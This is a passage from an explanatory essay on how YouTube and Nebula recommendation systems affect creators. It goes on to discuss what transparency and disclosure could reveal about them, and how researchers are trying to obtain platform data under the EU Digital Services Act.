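Sponsorships therefore partly protect creators from demonetization but do very little to protect them from a loss of recommendations. Eschebach and colleagues report that sponsors often set their payments by a channel's past views. Nebula partly protects creators from both, but it relies on YouTube to find customers. The reviewer in Android Authority's *I tried a $6/month YouTube Premium alternative* (2026) first heard of Nebula from creators on YouTube.

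Nebula gave Harrod a second income and somewhere to put a video that YouTube might restrict. This was useful insurance, a word one creator in Eschebach's study also used for it, but it left her far from independent. Her research career probably gave her more freedom than Nebula did, because she didn't need videos to pay her rent.

Nebula also has gatekeepers. Wiskus told the BBC that the service would lose its "flavour" if anybody could publish there, and one of Eschebach's interviewees compared its members to "the cool kids". Ownership gives some creators more control. A forum user called patrick reposted a statement in which Wiskus says that he and 43 other creators own Standard, which owns about 83% of the streaming service. If Nebula is the streaming platform that Harrod partly owns, she now has a financial interest in its success, which is relevant when she compares it with YouTube.

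YouTube may be trying to make such alternatives less attractive. Cobb (2026), in *Creatorverse*, relays reports that YouTube is paying creators not to partner with streaming services. The column is about YouTube's rivalry with Netflix, so any payments presumably go to channels much larger than Harrod's.

### Nebula builds its own algorithm

Nebula now has content-recommendation algorithms, though the BBC wrote in 2021 that it had none. In an undated blog post, Nebula explains that it had expected subscribers to come for creators they already knew, but that they quickly started exploring. A row of the latest videos helped them explore until one news channel began filling it every morning and people asked for a mute button. With 10 to 15 new videos a day and more creators joining, Nebula decided that muting would not work for long and that subscribers really wanted recommendations.

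The post says that recommendation algorithms made the careers of Nebula's creators possible, and that creators resent them mainly for being opaque. Nebula set itself three rules. Creators and viewers should have a reasonable understanding of the system, viewers should have tools to control what they see, and creators should be able to influence what appears after their videos. The last rule departs most from a system based only on viewers' behavior. It could also help creators send viewers to their friends' videos, which viewers don't always want.

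Nebula has a public page with what it calls a conceptual, not technical, description of the system. According to Nebula, editors choose most of the rows on the Featured page, while software makes the recommendations in places such as "Recommended for You" and "Up Next". Creators can use the page to learn where an algorithm is at work, but it doesn't have enough detail to explain why a particular video did badly.

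Nebula's recommendations seem to be much less personalized than YouTube's. Android Authority's reviewer found in August 2026 that watch history had little effect on them, ran short of things to watch after a week and was back on YouTube within the month. This is one person's experience, and the small catalog was a large part of the problem. Still, if Nebula is weak at matching videos to new viewers, its creators will probably continue to depend on YouTube, which is good at it.

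### How creators adapt

A creator can see that views have fallen but usually can't tell why. The audience may have lost interest, a rival may have published something better, or YouTube may have changed its ranking. One creator's testimony, including Harrod's, is therefore weak evidence about how recommendations work, even when it accurately describes what happened to the channel. Ten of the 12 creators in Eschebach's study felt they didn't understand the system.

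Creators still form theories about how the algorithm works. For *Creator-friendly Algorithms* (2023), Choi, Lee and colleagues interviewed 14 YouTubers in South Korea and held design workshops with 12. All 14 described being "blessed" by the algorithm, such as by a sudden jump in views, and many then tried to make it happen again by choosing trendy topics. When this kept failing, they felt "doomed" and began to ignore the algorithm or look for other ways to grow. One, who ran a computer science channel, thought it favored addictive entertainment over educational videos. The researchers had recruited people who already believed the algorithm had affected them, and the participants didn't always distinguish recommendations from search. So the study is good evidence of how such beliefs shape creators' work, but it can't show whether the beliefs are true.

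Many creators also turn to YouTube videos for advice. In *Learning the algorithm*, Urban (2026) used computational analysis to find recurring ideas in 179 videos about the platform's algorithm. The videos presented visibility as something creators could improve through metrics, strategy and self-discipline. Urban argues that creators can learn to interpret their numbers without being able to reliably control the results, because the system is probabilistic, has several goals and keeps changing. They then blame themselves for outcomes they can't control. Bruns (2026) reports a stronger conclusion in *How User Understandings of Algorithmic Governance Serve to Extend the Power*, a set of notes on a talk Urban gave in July 2026, that learning about algorithms draws people further into this cycle.

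That challenges anyone who, like Harrod, promotes AI literacy, but the evidence for it is limited. Videos that promise to explain the algorithm will naturally make it sound manageable, and analyzing them can't show what viewers do with the advice. Literacy can also include knowing how unlikely success is. Harrod warns that very few channels blow up, rather than telling creators that they will succeed if they study their metrics hard enough.

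In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger focuses on the audience rather than the algorithm. YouTube measures what people watch and shows creators the results, and creators make more of whatever did well. This changes the supply of videos, and the algorithm can only recommend what exists. Munger summarizes this as "demand creates its own supply". On this view, YouTube would shape political videos even with a much cruder recommendation system. In an earlier essay, Munger imagines a YouTube with the same videos, but played one after another like cable news, and bets that one viewer's experience of political videos would not have been very different.

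To support the argument, Munger sorted a large sample of political channels into those affiliated with media organizations and those run by independent YouTubers. The book finds significant differences between the two groups' audience figures, using more than 15 years of data. This fits the theory, but Munger chose to describe patterns rather than test causes, and the groups differ in many other ways, including money and staff. It is also unclear how far results from political channels apply to a part-time channel about AI.

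Creators also don't always give viewers what they click on. One full-time engineering YouTuber in Eschebach's study tested a positive and a negative title on the same video and reported that the negative one got "10 times the views", but still kept the channel positive.

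## Transparency: what Harrod asks for and what disclosure can show

Many disputes about YouTube, over both radicalization and lost views, persist because outsiders can't see enough of what the company does. Harrod's main demand of technology companies is transparency. She explained this in the March 2025 interview with AI6P, when the host asked what companies would have to do to regain people's trust. She was talking about AI companies in general, so applying her answers to YouTube's recommendations is an inference rather than her stated position.

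### What Harrod asks of AI companies

Harrod uses "trust" to mean that a company does what it says it will do, so she can trust companies whose conduct she dislikes and whose products she would never use.

Outsiders can only judge that kind of consistency if they can see what a company does as well as what it says. For a long time they couldn't do this with YouTube. Columbia Journalism Review's *The YouTube ‘radicalization engine’ debate continues* (2020) reports that YouTube claimed users were interacting with 70% less "borderline content" without giving exact numbers or defining the term. YouTube also said its internal data contradicted Virgilio Almeida's research, which had found that users moved toward more extreme content, but it refused to give the New York Times that data. Outsiders therefore couldn't check either claim, though both may have been true.

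Harrod wants companies to explain what a product does and how it affects the user, the user's community and the wider world. If she could have only one disclosure, she would choose training data, the material a model learns from. Most of it is Western and in English, she said, and people who know that can take it into account when they read a model's answers.

She also wants the information in a form ordinary people can read, like a nutrition label. Companies such as OpenAI already publish model cards, documents that describe a model, but she compared these to a 60-page privacy policy. She conceded that it would be hard to decide what to put on a label, and that few shoppers read the ones on food.

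A recommendation system learns mostly from records of what viewers do. A similar label for YouTube might therefore list which behavior the system learns from, what it predicts and how much each prediction counts. YouTube has published much of the information about behavior and predictions but little about how it weights the predictions, which matters a lot. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube programmer who worked on the algorithm, told Columbia Journalism Review that the goal in his time was total watch time, with "very little effort put into quality". A system with that goal could use many of the same signals as the one YouTube describes and still recommend very different videos.

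Harrod thinks simple labels haven't caught on because companies face little pressure to provide them. She called model cards "a very academic endeavor" and said industry has since overtaken academia in its influence over AI development. She also cited research that found people who know less about AI are more likely to use it, and she suspects many major AI companies would lose their customers if they were open. She hopes more trustworthy companies would then take their place.

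This is plausible, but a link between literacy and use doesn't show that reading a label would make anyone leave. YouTube might lose very few viewers, because no other service has a comparable catalog. For the same reason, competition alone probably won't force it to disclose much, which is a good argument for requiring disclosure by law.

### Is every system biased?

Harrod said in the same interview that no system is unbiased: "You just get to choose what the bias is." Her example was the health-care software that judged sickness by past spending. She argued that fixing its bias against people of color would require biasing it in the other direction.

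She also pointed out that bias is a statistical term. In statistics it has a simple definition:

bias = average estimate − true value

Suppose two groups of patients are equally sick, at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The software scores the first group correctly at 6, but it scores the second at 4, a bias of −2, because that group spends less on care. Adding 2 points to the second group's scores favors those patients compared with the old scores, but it removes the bias. Anyone who agrees that the software should measure sickness can accept this as a correction, whatever their other values.

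Harrod is right about the earlier step, since someone has to decide that the software should measure sickness. It could instead identify the patients who would benefit most from extra care, who may not be the sickest.

The same distinction applies to YouTube. If its model predicts that people will watch Spanish-language videos for 4 minutes and they watch for 6, fixing the error improves any ranking that uses watch time. But data can't settle whether watch time, survey ratings or accuracy should decide which video comes first. Even listing the newest videos first favors whoever uploads most, as Nebula discovered. Reducing one kind of error can also increase another, as when content moderation misses fewer videos but wrongly flags more.

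So Harrod's line is correct about what a system aims for and too strong about how accurately it gets there.

### Viewers, creators and researchers

Viewers want to know why a particular video appeared, creators want to know why a video's reach fell, and researchers want to know what happens to logged-in users over time, so no single disclosure is enough for all three groups.

| Disclosure | Viewer learns | Creator learns | Researcher learns | Still unknown |
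|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published code | Very little without expert help | Whether the system has a rule for demoting some videos | How the system combines its predictions | What the model has learned from viewers' data |
| List of ranking factors | Which habits affect recommendations | Which responses count | What to test | How much each factor mattered in one case |
| Exposure data | What YouTube has shown them | How often YouTube showed the video, and to whom | What logged-in users saw, including what they ignored | What people would have watched otherwise |
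| Platform experiment | What a change does to viewers on average | Whether a change reduces reach on average | What effect recommendations have | Which individuals were affected |

Published code would explain only part of how YouTube recommends videos. It might show that YouTube multiplies the chance of a click by the expected watch time, but both numbers come from a model trained on viewers' behavior, so two companies with different viewers could run the same code and recommend very different videos.

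A short explanation such as "because you watched this tennis match" would probably help a viewer more, although the match may be only one of many inputs that mattered. Viewers can run a crude but useful experiment by pausing or deleting their watch history and seeing what changes.

Creators can learn a good deal from exposure data. For views that come from recommendations:

views = times shown × share of people who click

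Suppose a creator's videos usually get 10,000 views from 200,000 showings, a click rate of 5%, but a new video gets only 4,000 views. If YouTube showed the new video 200,000 times, the click rate fell to 2%, and the title or subject is a likely reason. If the click rate stayed at 5%, YouTube showed the video only 80,000 times. The creator still wouldn't know whether YouTube showed it less because it had demoted the video, because it had found better videos for the slot, or because early viewers had left after a minute.

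Views normally vary so much that demotion is very hard to spot. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites research that found a YouTube account's most popular video gets, on average, 40 times the views of its median video. In the essay's simulation of a post spreading through a social network, making users 10% less likely to see the post hardly changed its reach, while making them 20% less likely cut its reach tenfold. YouTube relies much less on sharing between users, so the tenfold figure may not apply there, but a YouTube creator could still easily confuse demotion with bad luck.

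Researchers would benefit most from exposure data on logged-in users. Such data would address the objection to logged-out studies and cover far more people than volunteer studies can. In Chen's study, only about seven people, 0.6% of participants, did most of the extremist viewing. The same share of a million users would be 6,000 people.

An experiment can separate the effect of recommendations from what people wanted anyway, which exposure data alone can't do. Suppose YouTube gave a million randomly chosen users its normal recommendations and another million only videos from their subscriptions. If 1.2% of the first group and 0.9% of the second later watched an extremist channel, the normal recommendations caused a net increase of about 3,000 viewers. The experiment couldn't identify which of the first group's 12,000 viewers watched because of the recommendations. It also wouldn't measure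 any effect on what creators make, since both groups would choose from the same videos.

Platforms constantly run experiments like this to test new features. Researchers have asked for the results, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

### Privacy, trade secrets and manipulation

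The privacy objection is strongest against releasing exposure data. A full record of what someone watches can reveal their health, religion or sexuality, and removing names isn't enough, because few people watch the same dozen obscure videos. Researchers can reduce the risk by working in a secure system and publishing only totals, but then other scientists can't easily check the results. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, suggest that very sensitive research may need new forms of peer review. Platforms have argued that researchers would handle such data carelessly. According to Bruns, Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell it to paying customers. That is a fair complaint about the platforms, but the data is still sensitive.

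Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold a trained model or its exact weights, which a rival could copy, but not to withhold results. A competitor can't build a better recommendation system from knowing that 1% of YouTube's recommendations lead to extremist channels.

Disclosing some details would create a serious risk of manipulation. If YouTube published the exact score at which its software treats a video as borderline, creators could keep editing a video until it scored just below that threshold. But secrecy offers limited protection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous when YouTube ranked videos by click rate. Creators didn't need the code to do this, because they could see which thumbnails worked.

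In all three cases, it makes sense to give the public general explanations and overall results, and to reserve detailed records for researchers who can protect them.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act takes roughly this approach. Its strictest rules apply to YouTube and other services used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission can fine providers of these services up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

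Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. This disclosure has the same limits as any other list of ranking factors. Where a platform offers a choice of feeds, users must also be able to find and change the setting easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict things like a person's interests. It doesn't specify what should replace profiling, so a platform could rank by popularity or by date, which would favor different videos.

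The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta under these rules. Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen a feed without profiling back to the profiled one when they moved around the app or reopened it, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*. An Amsterdam court ruled against Meta on October 2, 2025. Meta changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). It lost its appeal on March 10, and the appeal court doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million.

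Even then, somebody had to check that Meta complied. In Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), published in August, the group writes that it had used Meta's platforms more than ever in the preceding months, just to check whether the company was following the court's orders. This is Harrod's idea of trust put into practice, and testing one setting took a lawsuit and months of work. The case is also a limited precedent for YouTube, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) is a ruling on a preliminary injunction, and Peers notes that EU case law hasn't yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act.

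Creators have a right to complain when a platform removes or demotes their posts, but using it can be hard. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made Meta's promises to simplify the process legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The right covers only moderation decisions, so it doesn't help a creator whose video simply ranks lower than it used to.

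### Researchers are still waiting for the data

Article 40 is the part of the Act most relevant to the radicalization debate. It gives researchers one route to public data and another to non-public data. The non-public data includes exposure logs and moderation records, according to Ohme and Seiling (2026) in *Finally, Access*. Harrod reportedly thought typical academics were unlikely to get YouTube's own data. Academics have had a legal way to request it since detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

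Applicants for non-public data must study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections, and show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must apply separately for each platform but don't have to be based in the EU. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides on the application. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

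Goanta and Iamnitchi were on a team that applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the request on February 19, 2026, finding fault on five of seven points. The team had not even proved its academic status, because it had submitted documents that weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame but note that they applied before much of the official guidance existed. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

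Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported an official saying at the time that no researcher had obtained access. Regulators still hadn't approved any request for non-public data by Weller's talk on September 16. The system hasn't yet produced the evidence that the YouTube debate lacks, though a first year of slow decisions doesn't mean it will fail.

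Even after approval, when a regulator issues a formal request, the platform can ask for changes and the dispute can go to mediation, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson. Researchers also have to guess what to ask for, because the catalogs in which platforms must describe their data are still highly superficial, in Weller's view. The law doesn't define "data" either. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer only anonymized totals and ready-made datasets. If so, a researcher might get the average number of extremist videos YouTube recommends but not the sequence that any one viewer saw.
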